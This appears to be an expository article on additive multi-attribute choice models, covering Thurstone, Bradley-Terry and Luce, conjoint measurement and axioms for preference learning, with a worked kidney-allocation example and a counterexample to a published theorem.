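# Additive Multi-Attribute Choice Models for Learning Human Preferences: Identifiability and Conditional Factors

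## What an additive choice model says

An additive multi-attribute choice model predicts how often a person will choose one option over another when each option has several features. The model gives every feature a number, adds the numbers for each option, and converts the gap between the two sums into a probability. Psychologists and statisticians developed most of its components between the 1920s and the 1950s to measure things that have no natural unit, such as the quality of handwriting or the taste of food. Researchers now use these models to learn people's moral and personal preferences from comparisons.

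Suppose two patients are candidates for the one available kidney. Patient A has two dependents and would gain ten years of life from the transplant. Patient B has no dependents and would gain twenty years. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, modeled people's choices between patients like these. The patients are the options, and the number of dependents and the years of life gained are their attributes. The model assigns a number, called an attribute score, to each attribute's value. If each dependent scores 0.6 and each year of life scores 0.05 (figures invented for easy arithmetic), Patient A has attribute scores of 1.2 and 0.5, which add up to a total score of 1.7. Patient B has 0 and 1.0, for a total of 1.0.

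### From scores to a probability

If people always chose the higher total, the model could stop there. They do not, and so the model also needs a link function, F, which turns the difference in total scores (here 0.7) into a probability. For options x and y with n attributes each, the formula is

P(x over y) = F( [h₁(x₁) + … + hₙ(xₙ)] − [h₁(y₁) + … + hₙ(yₙ)] )

where x₁ is the value of x's first attribute and h₁ is the function that gives this value its score. F is increasing, so a larger advantage means a higher probability. It also satisfies F(−t) = 1 − F(t), so that the chance of choosing A and the chance of choosing B add up to one, and two options with equal totals each have a chance of one half.

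The most common choice for F is the logistic function, F(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). A difference of 0.7 gives 0.668, so the person picks patient A about two times in three. With this link, the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), equal the score difference, so each attribute multiplies the odds by its own factor. The dependents multiply the odds in A's favor by e^1.2, or about 3.3. The ten years of life that A lacks multiply them by e^−0.5, or about 0.61, which brings the odds to roughly two to one.

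The main alternative is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives what statisticians call a probit model. Fed the same difference of 0.7, it returns 0.758. Most of that gap is a matter of units, since the standard normal curve has a standard deviation of 1 and the logistic curve one of about 1.8. Shrink every score to 62 percent of its size and the probit model also gives 0.668 for patient A. The two links then stay close: where the logistic model predicts 0.891, the rescaled probit model predicts 0.904. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, report that the two fitted models are usually very similar in practice. But a score of 0.6 means nothing until one knows which link goes with it. (Statisticians often reserve the name "link function" for the inverse of F, which runs from probabilities back to scores. The logit and the probit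 are inverses in this sense.)

### Noisy values, worths and ratios

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone offered an explanation for why choices are probabilistic. An observer who compares the same two specimens on different occasions does not always give the same answer. Thurstone inferred that the impression each specimen makes fluctuates around a most common value, and that the observer prefers whichever impression is stronger at the moment. For the kidney patients, A's momentary value is 1.7 plus noise and B's is 1.0 plus noise. If the two noises are independent and normal, each with a standard deviation of 1, their difference has a standard deviation of √2. The chance that A comes out ahead is then the cumulative normal at 0.7/√2, which is 0.690.

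Thurstone ran this calculation in reverse. He took the observed proportion of judgments, looked up the matching point on the normal curve, and multiplied by 1.4142 to get the distance between two specimens on the scale. This was the simplest of his five cases, and he recommended it only for "rather coarse scaling". His general law lets some specimens produce more noise than others. A given gap in scores then yields a probability nearer one half when one of the options is hard to judge, so the probability no longer depends on the score difference alone. If one reads the additive formula in Thurstone's way, it therefore assumes equal noise.

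The noise can represent either variation in one person's judgments or differences between people. Thurstone first described a single observer who judges each pair many times, then extended the law to a group in which each member judges each pair once. The extension requires impressions to be normally distributed across people, which he thought was a safe assumption if the group "is not split in some curious way with ...".

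In 1952, the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry defined a choice model without a noise term. They gave each option a positive worth and set the probability of choosing x over y at worth(x)/(worth(x) + worth(y)). The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had proposed the same rule for chess players in the late 1920s. If an option's worth is e raised to its total score, the rule is identical to the logistic model. Patient A's worth is then 5.47 and patient B's is 2.72, so the probability of choosing A over B is 5.47/8.19, again 0.668.

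Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, illustrated the rule with a taste test of four versions of a food product. The fitted worths were 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143. These worths imply a probability of 0.69 that tasters prefer the second version to the third. In the data, tasters preferred the second in 46 of 63 comparisons, or 73 percent. Nobody compared the third version with the fourth, but the worths still imply a probability of 0.62 that tasters would prefer the third. The model for this test gives each version a single worth and doesn't use attributes. An extension, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Bradley Terry model* entry attributes to A. Springall, adds attributes by making the logarithm of the worth a weighted sum of an option's features.

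In 1959 the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce extended the ratio to choices among any number of options. The probability of choosing an option is its worth divided by the sum of the worths of all the options on offer. Economists call this rule multinomial logit. If a patient C joins the list with the same total score as B, patient A's chance falls from 0.67 to 5.47/10.91, or 0.50, while the odds of A against B stay at two to one. Luce made this constancy his central axiom, and critics object to it. If C is practically a copy of B, one might expect a person who favors A two times in three to keep doing so, and to divide the remaining third between B and C. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, mention this objection under its usual name, the red bus–blue bus problem. It doesn't apply when people only ever see two options, because Luce's rule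 is then the same as the Bradley–Terry model.

The Luce and Bradley-Terry models can be derived in the same way as Thurstone's, but with a different noise distribution. If an impression is the average of many small stimuli, its distribution approaches the normal curve, which gives Thurstone's model. If it is the largest of those stimuli, its distribution typically approaches a skewed curve called the Gumbel or double exponential distribution, as Hamilton and colleagues explain. The difference between two independent Gumbel noises of equal spread has a logistic distribution, so a person with this kind of noise follows the Bradley-Terry model when choosing between two options and Luce's rule when choosing among more. Economists call all such models random utility models, whatever the noise distribution.

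Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, proved that other noise distributions produce exactly the same pair probabilities as the Gumbel. So even a perfect logistic fit to paired comparisons does not identify the noise that produced the choices. If people also choose among three options, the Gumbel is the only independent, identically distributed noise that agrees with Luce's choice axiom.

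### The shapes of an attribute score

The formula adds scores across attributes but does not restrict how each score varies with its attribute. A linear score rises by the same amount with each additional dependent. A threshold score depends only on whether the patient has any dependents. A score with diminishing returns, often a logarithm, rises by less with each additional dependent. In the table, all three shapes have the same scores for zero and for two dependents.

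| Shape of the score | 0 dependents | 1 dependent | 2 dependents | Chance of choosing a patient with 2 over one with 1, other things equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.65 |
| Threshold | 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.50 |
| Diminishing returns | 0 | 0.76 | 1.20 | 0.61 |

All three models are additive and predict that patient A is chosen over patient B with probability 0.668. Ordinary logistic regression on the differences between two patients' attributes, with one weight per attribute, can represent only the model in the linear row.

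The other shapes plausibly describe how people decide. Cousins and colleagues simulated decision-makers that followed rules people had reported in interviews. One rule gives a patient one point for having dependents and another for having waited more than six years. A second rule takes the logarithm of the years of life gained and rounds it down, so a few extra years often make no difference.

### Expressiveness, identification and process

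Three questions about an additive model have separate answers: whether it predicts a person's choices well, whether the person chooses by adding up scores, and whether the fitted numbers are those scores. Good predictions alone don't establish that the answer to either of the other two questions is yes.

One question is whether a sum can reproduce the choices at all. Suppose dependents can be 0, 1 or 2 and life gained can be 10, 20 or 30 years. That makes nine possible patients and 36 pairs, so a person could in principle have 36 unrelated choice probabilities. A score-difference model, which gives each patient a total score, has only eight free numbers once the link is fixed. An additive model has four, and a linear one has two. Each reduction rules out some pattern of choice. Total scores cannot reproduce a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, as Fang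 and colleagues point out using rock-paper-scissors. An additive model also cannot reproduce an interaction, such as a person who counts years of life only for patients without dependents. A linear model also cannot reproduce the threshold in the table. Bradley found that the Bradley-Terry model usually fitted data from food testing, and that when it failed, one product often had a characteristic that the others lacked.

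Identification concerns whether the choices determine the scores. If we add 5 to the score for every number of dependents, including zero, both patients' totals rise by 5, their difference stays at 0.7, and no prediction changes. The score of 1.2 for two dependents is therefore informative only relative to the score for none. A dataset can also fail to determine scores that a better dataset would. For example, ten thousand comparisons of patient A with patient B would not distinguish the rows of the table, because neither patient has exactly one dependent.

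An additive model's scores may not describe how a person decided, even if the model reproduces every choice and the choices determine the scores. A person who looks at only one attribute each time, dependents two times out of three and years of life the third time, chooses A over B about as often as a person who adds scores. Comparisons of other patients would distinguish the two, because the first person ignores how large the differences are. But no set of paired comparisons can distinguish the Gumbel account from a process in which each option's momentary value comes from an exponential distribution whose mean is the option's worth. Hamilton and colleagues show that this process also produces the Bradley-Terry probabilities, although its noise is different.

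These problems also arise when AI systems are trained on human judgments. Developers of language models commonly fit a reward model, which gives a total score to each response to a prompt. The standard version predicts which of two responses a human judge preferred by applying the logistic function to the difference between their scores. Training then pushes the system toward high-scoring responses, including responses unlike any that a judge compared. If the reward model's form cannot express an interaction that people care about, the system will make the same mistake wherever that interaction matters. If the data do not determine some scores, two developers with the same data can produce systems that behave differently on new cases, and neither can safely present the fitted scores as what people value.

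Cousins and colleagues accept that accurate prediction may be enough for an online recommender system, but they argue that it is not enough in health care or criminal sentencing, where people expect an AI system to justify a decision as a human would. Kidney allocation also has no correct answers to test a model against, so in their view the people who rely on a model must be able to understand and evaluate how it decides.

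## What rankings of options reveal about additive scores

If people always chose the option with the higher total score, their choices would reveal only an order, from the best option to the worst, possibly with ties. In this noiseless case, the additive value model states that a person considers x at least as good as y exactly when

h₁(x₁) + … + hₙ(xₙ) ≥ h₁(y₁) + … + hₙ(yₙ)

Conjoint measurement, a theory that economists and mathematical psychologists developed in the 1960s, gives the conditions under which a ranking fits this formula and shows how much such a ranking reveals about the scores. Bouyssou, Marchant and colleagues point out in *Modelling Preferences* (2015) that an analyst can check a condition before estimating any scores, by describing the situations it covers and asking a client how they would choose. If the answers violate the condition, the analyst can reject the model.

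Any total score, additive or not, requires the ranking to be complete and transitive, and ties must be transitive too. R. Duncan Luce gave a counterexample to the transitivity of ties in 1956. A coffee drinker is indifferent between any two cups that differ by one grain of sugar, but not between an unsweetened cup and one with a thousand grains. If each tie meant equal total scores, adding one grain at a time would never change the score, so the first and last cups would have equal scores too.

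### Preferential independence

Additive scores impose a stronger condition called preferential independence, which means that a value two options share does not affect how they rank. The shared value adds the same amount to both totals, so it cancels. If two kidney patients are both 40 years old and a person favors the first, that person must still favor the first when both patients are 60.

A diner who prefers red wine to white with meat, but white to red with fish, violates this condition. In an additive model, the first preference requires h(meat) + h(red) > h(meat) + h(white), so h(red) > h(white). The second requires h(fish) + h(white) > h(fish) + h(red), so h(white) > h(red), which contradicts the first.

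Bouyssou and colleagues cite several decision analysts who blame almost all such failures on a poor choice of attributes. In the dinner example, one could replace the wine's color with whether the wine suits the dish. An additive score would then work, but the analyst must already know about the interaction to choose that attribute. Generalized additive models instead let the wine's score depend on the dish.

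Independence can also fail without any reversal. Planners sometimes rate a schedule by its least satisfied constraint, a reasonable rule that no sum of scores reproduces. A schedule that satisfies two constraints to degrees 0.6 and 0.7 then beats one with degrees 0.6 and 0.5. If the shared 0.6 drops to 0.3, both schedules are rated 0.3 and tie.

With three or more attributes, checking one attribute at a time is not enough. Suppose a person scores patients by multiplying the years of life gained by the chance that the transplant succeeds, then adding three points per dependent. More dependents, more years and a better chance each raise a patient's rank, whatever the other values are. But the trade-off between dependents and years depends on the chance of success. At a chance of 0.9, a patient with no dependents and 20 years to gain (18 points) ranks above one with two dependents and 10 years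 (15 points). At 0.5, the second patient ranks higher, with 11 points to 10. Full preferential independence rules out this reversal because it also covers pairs of patients who differ on several attributes at once.

### Interactions that disappear on another scale

Some interactions between attributes are compatible with an additive ranking. Health economists often value a treatment by multiplying the years of life it provides by a weight for the quality of those years, so an improvement in quality is worth more to someone who has longer to live. But the logarithm of this product is the sum of the two logarithms, and it ranks treatments with positive values in the same order.

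| Total score | Quality 0.5 | Quality 0.9 | Gain from better quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product, 10 years | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Product, 20 years | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| Logarithm, 10 years | 1.61 | 2.20 | 0.59 |
| Logarithm, 20 years | 2.30 | 2.89 | 0.59 |

Both scales put the four treatments in the same order, but quality and years interact strongly on the first scale and not at all on the second. The ranking alone therefore gives no evidence for or against the claim that quality matters more in a longer life. Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, describe the choice between a product and a sum as a convention. Physicists write mass as density times volume, while psychologists and economists usually prefer sums.

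Converting the product to a sum requires every factor to be positive. If some states of health are worse than death and have negative weights, an extra year raises the product in good health but lowers it in those states. The preference for more years then reverses depending on the state of health, and no change of scale can remove this interaction.

### Double cancellation

When two attributes have only two values each, any complete and transitive ranking that satisfies preferential independence fits an additive model. With three values each, the ranking must also satisfy double cancellation. This means that for any values a, b and c of the first attribute and p, q and r of the second, if (a, q) is at least as good as (b, r), and (b, p) is at least as good as (c, q), then (a, p) is at least as good as (c, r).

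To derive it, write the two premises as inequalities between sums:

h₁(a) + h₂(q) ≥ h₁(b) + h₂(r)

h₁(b) + h₂(p) ≥ h₁(c) + h₂(q)

Adding the inequalities puts h₁(b) and h₂(q) on both sides. Cancelling these terms leaves h₁(a) + h₂(p) ≥ h₁(c) + h₂(r), which is the conclusion.

Suppose someone ranking kidney patients puts two dependents and 20 years above one dependent and 30 years, and one dependent and 10 years above no dependents and 20 years. In each case, one more dependent outweighs ten more years. An additive model must then rank two dependents and 10 years above no dependents and 30 years. The table gives total scores for a person who ranks that last pair the other way.

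| | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 dependents | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 dependent | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 dependents | 4 | 8 | 9 |

The scores rise along every row and down every column, so this person always prefers more dependents and more years, other things equal. The premises hold, since 8 exceeds 7 and 3 exceeds 2, but the conclusion fails because 4 is less than 6. No increasing transformation, including the logarithm, can therefore turn these scores into sums of one term per attribute. This shows that an interaction can be impossible to remove even when the preferred direction of each attribute never changes.

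### How ties determine the scores

These conditions follow from the additive model. It is harder to prove that a ranking which satisfies them must have additive scores. The economist Gérard Debreu proved this in 1960 for attributes that vary continuously. In 1964, Luce and the statistician John Tukey published a proof that, according to Narens and Luce, needed weaker and purely algebraic assumptions. *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (Debreu, 1960, online 2013) uses a geometric result about three families of parallel lines in a plane, which G. Thomsen had first proved under more restrictive assumptions. If the two attributes are the axes of a graph, the three families are the vertical lines, the horizontal lines and the indifference curves, which connect options that tie. When the scores are additive, rescaling each axis to show its attribute's score makes the indifference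 curves parallel straight lines too.

The algebraic proof constructs the scores. Bouyssou and colleagues illustrate the method with Thierry, a student who wants to buy a sports car. An analyst describes a car that costs €16,500 and takes 29.5 seconds in an acceleration test, and asks what time would make an otherwise identical car costing €17,500 equally good. Thierry answers 29.2 seconds. The analyst then gives the cheaper car a time of 29.2 seconds and repeats the question, and Thierry answers 28.9. His next answers are 28.7, 28.5, 28.3 and 28.1.

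Each of these steps offsets the same difference in price, so in an additive model they all add the same amount to the acceleration score. Similar questions about slower cars give 30 and 31 seconds, so improving from 31 to 30 seconds is worth as much to Thierry as improving from 28.9 to 28.7. Measurement theorists call a series of values with equally spaced scores a standard sequence. A second sequence, built from price changes that each offset the same step in acceleration, gives the scores for price.

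Thierry never has to say how important acceleration is, and Bouyssou and colleagues consider questions about importance meaningless in this model. An attribute's weight depends on the range of values being compared. If all the cars on his list cost between €16,000 and €17,000, price would account for little of the difference between their total scores, even though his preferences would be the same.

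With only two attributes, the construction can break down. Let (2, 1) stand for an option two steps up the first sequence and one step up the second. The construction ensures that (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all tie, that (3, 0) ties with (2, 1), and that (0, 3) ties with (1, 2). But the assumptions so far do not ensure that (2, 1) ties with (1, 2), which an additive score requires. The missing assumption is the Thomsen condition, which is double cancellation with ties in place of "at least as good as". Because (2, 0) ties with (0, 2) and (0, 1) ties with (1, 0), it implies that (2, 1) ties with (1, 2). Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, derive the condition by adding two equations, just as above.

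A third attribute makes the assumption unnecessary. Suppose one step on the third attribute ties with one step on either of the other two, and start from (2, 1, 0).

1. Exchanging the step on the second attribute for one on the third gives (2, 0, 1), which ties with the starting point.
2. Since (2, 0) ties with (1, 1) when the third attribute is at 0, preferential independence means that they also tie when it is at 1. So (2, 0, 1) ties with (1, 1, 1).
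3. By the same reasoning, (1, 2, 0) ties with (0, 2, 1), which ties with (1, 1, 1).

Both (2, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0) tie with (1, 1, 1), so they tie with each other. Preferential independence serves the same purpose here as the Thomsen condition does for two attributes.

The full theorem needs two assumptions about the set of options. First, both attributes must affect the ranking if there are two, and at least three must if there are more. Second, the values must be fine enough that if one value of an attribute makes an option better than some target and another makes it worse, a value in between produces an exact tie. Under these assumptions, additive scores exist if and only if the ranking is complete, transitive, preferentially independent and Archimedean, and also satisfies the Thomsen condition when there are just two attributes. The Archimedean condition means that a series of equal steps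 cannot continue forever below a fixed limit, so no improvement is infinitely more valuable than another.

The scores hᵢ are then almost unique. Any other additive scores for the same ranking have the form αhᵢ + βᵢ, with one positive multiplier α for all attributes and a separate constant βᵢ for each. Ratios between score differences are therefore fixed, so if one extra dependent is worth twelve extra years under one set of scores, the same holds under every other set.

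The assumption about fine values is hard to satisfy. Years of life nearly satisfy it, but a patient's number of dependents does not, because it must be a whole number. Abdellaoui and Gonzales mention extensions that require it of only a few attributes, but their conditions are harder to use. The theorem also assumes that the person can rank every combination of values, including cars that nobody makes. In *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, Wakker (1988) generalized Debreu's theorem and argued that the algebraic approach is preferable to the more common topological one.

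### What a finite ranking leaves open

Real data contain a limited number of comparisons and usually few exact ties. The nine patients in the earlier example have 0, 1 or 2 dependents and 10, 20 or 30 years to gain. Suppose someone ranks them in the order given by the invented scores of 0.6 per dependent and 0.05 per year. If we keep the scores for years, so that each ten-year step is worth 0.5, this ranking requires only that the first and the second dependent each be worth between 0.5 and 1.0.

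The first dependent could therefore be worth 0.95 and the second 0.55, which means diminishing returns. The first could equally be worth 0.55 and the second 0.95, which means increasing returns. Both versions match the person's preferences on all 36 pairs, but they can rank new patients differently. Suppose one patient has one dependent and 25 years to gain, and another has two dependents and 10 years to gain. With diminishing returns, the first patient scores higher, 2.20 to 2.00. With increasing returns, the second scores higher, 2.00 to 1.80.

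More ties would help, because a tie gives an equation, while a strict preference gives only an inequality. *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* relates how unique the scores are on finite sets to the number of independent ties. The nine patients involve four score differences between neighboring values. One of these can serve as the unit, so three independent ties would determine the other three.

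*Assessing a set of additive utility functions for multicriteria decision-making* (Jacquet-Lagreze and Siskos, 1982) introduced the UTA method (from the French for "additive utilities"), which infers scores from a ranking of a few familiar options. The method divides each attribute's range into equal intervals and treats the scores at the breakpoints as unknowns, with straight lines between them. The worst value of each attribute scores 0, and the scores of the best values add up to 1. These conditions fix the constants and the multiplier that no ranking can determine. A linear program solves for scores that never fall as an attribute improves and that reproduce the ranking. Each option has an error term that can raise or lower its total, and the program minimizes the sum of these errors.

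If the minimum is zero, at least one additive model fits. If it is positive, no additive model with those breakpoints fits. The analyst can then add breakpoints, ask the person to reconsider the ranking, or accept an approximation.

If one set of scores fits a ranking perfectly, many others usually do too. Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński (2008), in *Ordinal regression revisited*, object that analysts choose one of these sets arbitrarily or leave the choice to people who have no good way to make it. Their method, now called robust ordinal regression, keeps every compatible set and drops the straight-line requirement, so scores only have to be non-decreasing. One option is necessarily at least as good as another if its total is at least as high under every compatible set, and possibly at least as good if this holds under at least one. To test for necessity, a computer subtracts the second option's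 total from the first's, finds the smallest difference that any compatible set allows, and checks that it is not negative.

In the example, each of the two new patients is possibly better than the other, so neither is necessarily better. Before the person states any preference, one option is necessarily at least as good as another only if it is at least as good on every attribute. Each comparison the person makes can add necessary preferences and eliminate possible ones.

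Necessary preferences can go well beyond the stated comparisons. In an example from Belahcene, Labreuche and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining robust additive utility models by sequences of preference swaps*, someone must choose between two offices. The first has a 45-minute commute, no gym and 450 square meters, and costs €5,000. The second has a 15-minute commute, a gym and 180 square meters, and costs €12,500. The person has compared only some other, hypothetical offices. Let C be the score gained when the commute falls from 50 minutes to 15, G the gain from a gym, S the gain when the size rises from 200 to 400 square meters, and P the gain when the cost falls from €12,000 to €5,000. The person's three judgments then amount to

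C + S ≥ G + P, P ≥ G + S, and G + S ≥ C

The last two give P ≥ C. Adding the first two and canceling S and P gives C ≥ 2G, which together with the third gives S ≥ G. Hence P + S ≥ C + G, so the lower cost and larger size together count at least as much as the shorter commute and the gym. The first office has at least the gains P and S, and the second has at most C and G, so every compatible set of scores ranks the first office at least as high as the second. Belahcene and colleagues turn such derivations into explanations for the user, each a chain of simple comparisons. The chain can be arbitrarily long in general, but they prove that its length is bounded when each attribute has only two reference levels.

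"Necessary" here means necessary if the additive model is correct. If the value of a gym depended on the length of the commute, the gains would not cancel this way and the conclusion might be wrong. We could not detect the mistake from the three judgments alone, because an additive model fits them perfectly.

### Strength of preference and noise

Even a complete ranking that determines the additive scores does not show how strongly a person prefers one option to another. Thierry's steps are equal because each offsets the same €1,000, but they may not feel equally large to him. In the table of treatments, better quality raises the score twice as much over 20 years as over 10 on the product scale, but by the same amount on the logarithmic scale. Someone who reports that the improvement over 20 years matters twice as much to them supplies information that no ranking contains. Wakker therefore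 treats strength of preference as a separate relation from the ranking.

A ranking also doesn't show how consistently a person chooses. If it records only the more frequent choice in each pair, someone who chooses patient A over patient B 51 percent of the time ranks A above B, just like someone who does so 99 percent of the time. If it comes from one choice per pair, a single slip can look like a violation of transitivity or double cancellation. The error terms in UTA absorb such conflicts, but they have no probability distribution, so we can't judge from the size of the minimum error whether the person slipped or their preferences really involve an interaction between attributes.

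Choice frequencies can distinguish between models that give the same rankings. Suppose people choose between quality 0.9 and quality 0.5, first with 10 years of life in both options and then with 20. If the total score is the logarithm of quality times years, the two options differ by 0.59 in both cases, so any link function predicts the same choice frequency for 10 years as for 20. If the total score is the product itself, the differences are 4 and 8, and a strictly increasing link function predicts that people choose the better quality more often with 20 years.

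## Which axioms about choice probabilities imply a sum of scores

Conditions on rankings cannot justify a link function, so justifying the whole additive choice model has to start from the choice probabilities. Cousins and colleagues state axioms about P(x over y) and argue that these imply, in order, a total score for each option, an increasing link function, and a sum over attributes. The axioms do imply the increasing link, although the published proof has a gap. They do not imply the sum, but a stronger axiom does.

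### The four axioms

1. Complementarity: P(x over y) = 1 − P(y over x).
2. Weak transitivity: there is a continuous function T such that P(x over z) = T(P(x over y), P(y over z)) for any three options.
3. Codomain span: for every option x and every probability p strictly between 0 and 1, there is an option y with P(x over y) = p.
4. Noninteractive compositionality (NC): change one attribute of x to get y′, change a different attribute of x to get y″, and make both changes to get y‴. Then P(x over y‴) can be computed from P(x over y′) and P(x over y″).

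Someone who tends to pick whichever patient appears on the left violates complementarity. The axiom also fixes the probability of choosing an option over an exact copy of itself at one half. Weak transitivity means that if we know how often a person chooses A over B and B over C, we can work out how often they choose A over C without knowing anything else about the three patients. NC is meant to express the idea that attributes do not interact. (A fifth axiom relaxes NC for context attributes.)

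### Scores with an arbitrary outer function

The first part of Theorem 3.4, the main result, assumes only complementarity and a countable set of options, such as any finite set. Under these assumptions, each option has a total score h(x), and P(x over y) = g(h(x) − h(y)) for some outer function g. Because g does not have to be increasing, this formula excludes almost nothing, even though it looks like a score-difference model.

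The proof gives the options the scores 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. No two pairs of these numbers have the same difference, so the difference reveals which pair the person is looking at, and g can serve as a lookup table. Suppose four patients A, B, C and D have the scores 1, 2, 4 and 8, and a person chooses between them with these probabilities:

| Comparison | Difference in scores | Probability |
|---|---|---|
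| A over B | −1 | 0.9 |
| B over C | −2 | 0.9 |
| A over C | −3 | 0.1 |
| C over D | −4 | 0.7 |
| B over D | −6 | 0.2 |
| A over D | −7 | 0.6 |

A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. The formula reproduces this cycle exactly, with values such as g(−1) = 0.9 and g(−3) = 0.1. It would fit any other six probabilities just as well if they satisfied complementarity, so the result adds no restriction beyond the one it assumed. The scores therefore can't be used to infer whom the person prefers. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that such scores are far from unique and that the choices may be intransitive.

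A sum of attribute scores would have some content even with an arbitrary g, because any value that two patients share would still cancel.

### From transitivity to an increasing link

The second part of the theorem adds weak transitivity and codomain span. Suppose that no choice is certain, so that every probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. Then T has three properties:

1. Grouping does not matter: T(T(p, q), r) = T(p, T(q, r)). Codomain span supplies four options w, x, y and z with P(w over x) = p, P(x over y) = q and P(y over z) = r, and both expressions equal P(w over z).
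2. One half changes nothing: T(p, ½) = p, because P(y over y) = ½.
3. Opposites cancel: T(p, 1 − p) = ½, because a comparison of x with y followed by one of y with x leads back to x.

Addition has the same properties, with 0 in place of ½ and −p in place of 1 − p.

These properties already rule out cycles. Combining T(p, q) with 1 − q gives back p, so for a fixed q, different values of p always give different results. Since T is continuous, it must be either increasing or decreasing in p for each q. At q = ½ it is increasing, because T(p, ½) = p. It cannot be decreasing at any other q, because two different values of p would then give the same result at some q in between. So T increases in p, and by the same reasoning it increases in q. If A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.9 each, then A beats C with probability T(0.9, 0.9), which is greater than T(0.9, ½) = 0.9.

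The link function comes from a theorem by the mathematician János Aczél, which *Lattices and Their Consistent Quantification* (2017) paraphrases. A continuous operation on an open interval that has the three properties is always addition on some other scale:

T(p, q) = F(F⁻¹(p) + F⁻¹(q))

Here F is continuous and strictly monotonic, and we can choose it to be increasing. The second and third properties give F(0) = ½ and F(−t) = 1 − F(t), as a link function requires. To find the scores, we pick any option r as a reference and set h(x) = F⁻¹(P(x over r)). Weak transitivity then gives P(x over y) = T(P(x over r), P(r over y)) = F(h(x) − h(y)), which is a score-difference model.

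The form of T depends on the link. With a logistic link, the odds multiply, so two probabilities of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) combine to odds of 81 to 1, or a probability of 0.988. With a probit link, they combine to 0.995.

Cousins and colleagues reach F by another route, but their argument has a gap. They argue that T is symmetric, meaning T(p, q) = T(q, p). They then cite a theorem about neural networks that process sets, and conclude that T(p, q) = ρ(φ(p) + φ(q)) for continuous functions ρ and φ that each return a single number. But for two inputs, the theorem lets φ return three numbers. Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2019), in *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets*, proved that two numbers are enough for two inputs but one is not. Their counterexample is the maximum, which is continuous and symmetric but cannot be written this way with a single-number φ.

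The maximum also satisfies the grouping property, but it fails the other two. It has no identity element among probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, and max(a, c) = max(b, c) does not imply a = b. Aczél's theorem uses all three properties, so it excludes the maximum. It also makes the argument for symmetry unnecessary, since *Aczélian n-ary semigroups* (2011) notes that symmetry was a redundant assumption for two inputs.

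### Luce's axiom and the logistic link

The axioms so far allow any continuous link function whose values cover the whole range between 0 and 1. By Theorem 3.7, the link must be logistic if the person also obeys Luce's choice axiom, under which adding options to a list does not change the odds between those already on it.

Suppose a person chooses A over B with odds of 2 to 1 and B over C with odds of 3 to 1. If all three patients are candidates for the same kidney, the axiom preserves both odds, so the person picks A six times for every three times they pick B and every one time they pick C. The odds of A against C are then 6 to 1, and they must stay at 6 to 1 when B drops out. The person therefore chooses A over C with probability 6/7, or 0.857. Since the odds multiply, the log-odds add, and this makes the link logistic. A probit link would give 0.865 for the same pair, or odds of about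 6.4 to 1. (The printed proof contains a misprint, P(C > A) where it needs P(C > B), which does not affect the result.)

This argument does not use codomain span, so it also applies to finite sets of options, but it requires choices among at least three options. Cousins and colleagues call the theorem "only interesting insofar as the model is believable", and the red bus–blue bus problem is one reason to doubt the model.

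### A model that satisfies the axioms without a sum

The third part of Theorem 3.4 states that complementarity, weak transitivity, codomain span and NC together imply additive attribute scores. A simple model that does not appear in the paper satisfies all four axioms and is not additive. Let each attribute take any real value, and let

P(x over y) = S(x)/(S(x) + S(y)), where S(x) = e^x₁ + … + e^xₙ

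This is a Bradley-Terry model in which each attribute adds to an option's worth, whereas in an additive model with a logistic link each attribute multiplies it.

The first three axioms are easy to check. P(x over y) and P(y over x) add up to one. The odds of x against z are S(x)/S(z), which equals S(x)/S(y) times S(y)/S(z), so weak transitivity holds with the logistic version of T. S takes every positive value, so for any x and any desired probability, some y gives that probability.

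For NC, suppose the first change multiplies the worth of x by r and the second multiplies it by s. The first change adds (r − 1)S(x) to the worth and the second adds (s − 1)S(x). Because they affect different terms of the sum, making both changes adds both amounts, and the worth becomes (r + s − 1)S(x). The three probabilities are therefore

P(x over y′) = 1/(1 + r)

P(x over y″) = 1/(1 + s)

P(x over y‴) = 1/(r + s)

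The first probability determines r, the second determines s, and r and s together determine the third probability. The same formula works for every starting option and every pair of attributes, so the model satisfies NC even on the strictest reading of "can be computed".

Now take a patient x whose dependents and years of life to gain each contribute 1 to the worth, for a total of 2. More dependents would raise the first contribution to 2, and more years to gain would raise the second to 3.

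| x compared with | Worth of the other patient | Odds for x | Probability of choosing x |
|---|---|---|---|
| y′ (more dependents) | 3 | 2/3 | 2/5 |
| y″ (more years) | 4 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| y‴ (both) | 5 | 2/5 | 2/7 |

If the log-odds were additive, the odds against y‴ would be 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, and the probability would be 1/4. The probability is 2/7 because the two improvements together change the odds by less than the product of their separate effects.

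No other choice of scores or link function makes this model additive. Suppose two patients' dependents contribute 1 and 2 to their worths. If the years contribute 1 for both, the worths are 2 and 3, and the person chooses the first patient with probability 2/5. If the years contribute 3 for both, the worths are 4 and 5, and the probability is 4/9. In an additive model, the shared years would cancel, so the probability would be the same in both cases whatever the link function. The third part of the theorem is therefore false as stated.

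This person's ranking of patients is still additive, because S is a sum of one term per attribute. The ranking therefore satisfies preferential independence, double cancellation and every other condition on rankings. The attributes interact only in the logarithm of S, which determines the choice probabilities.

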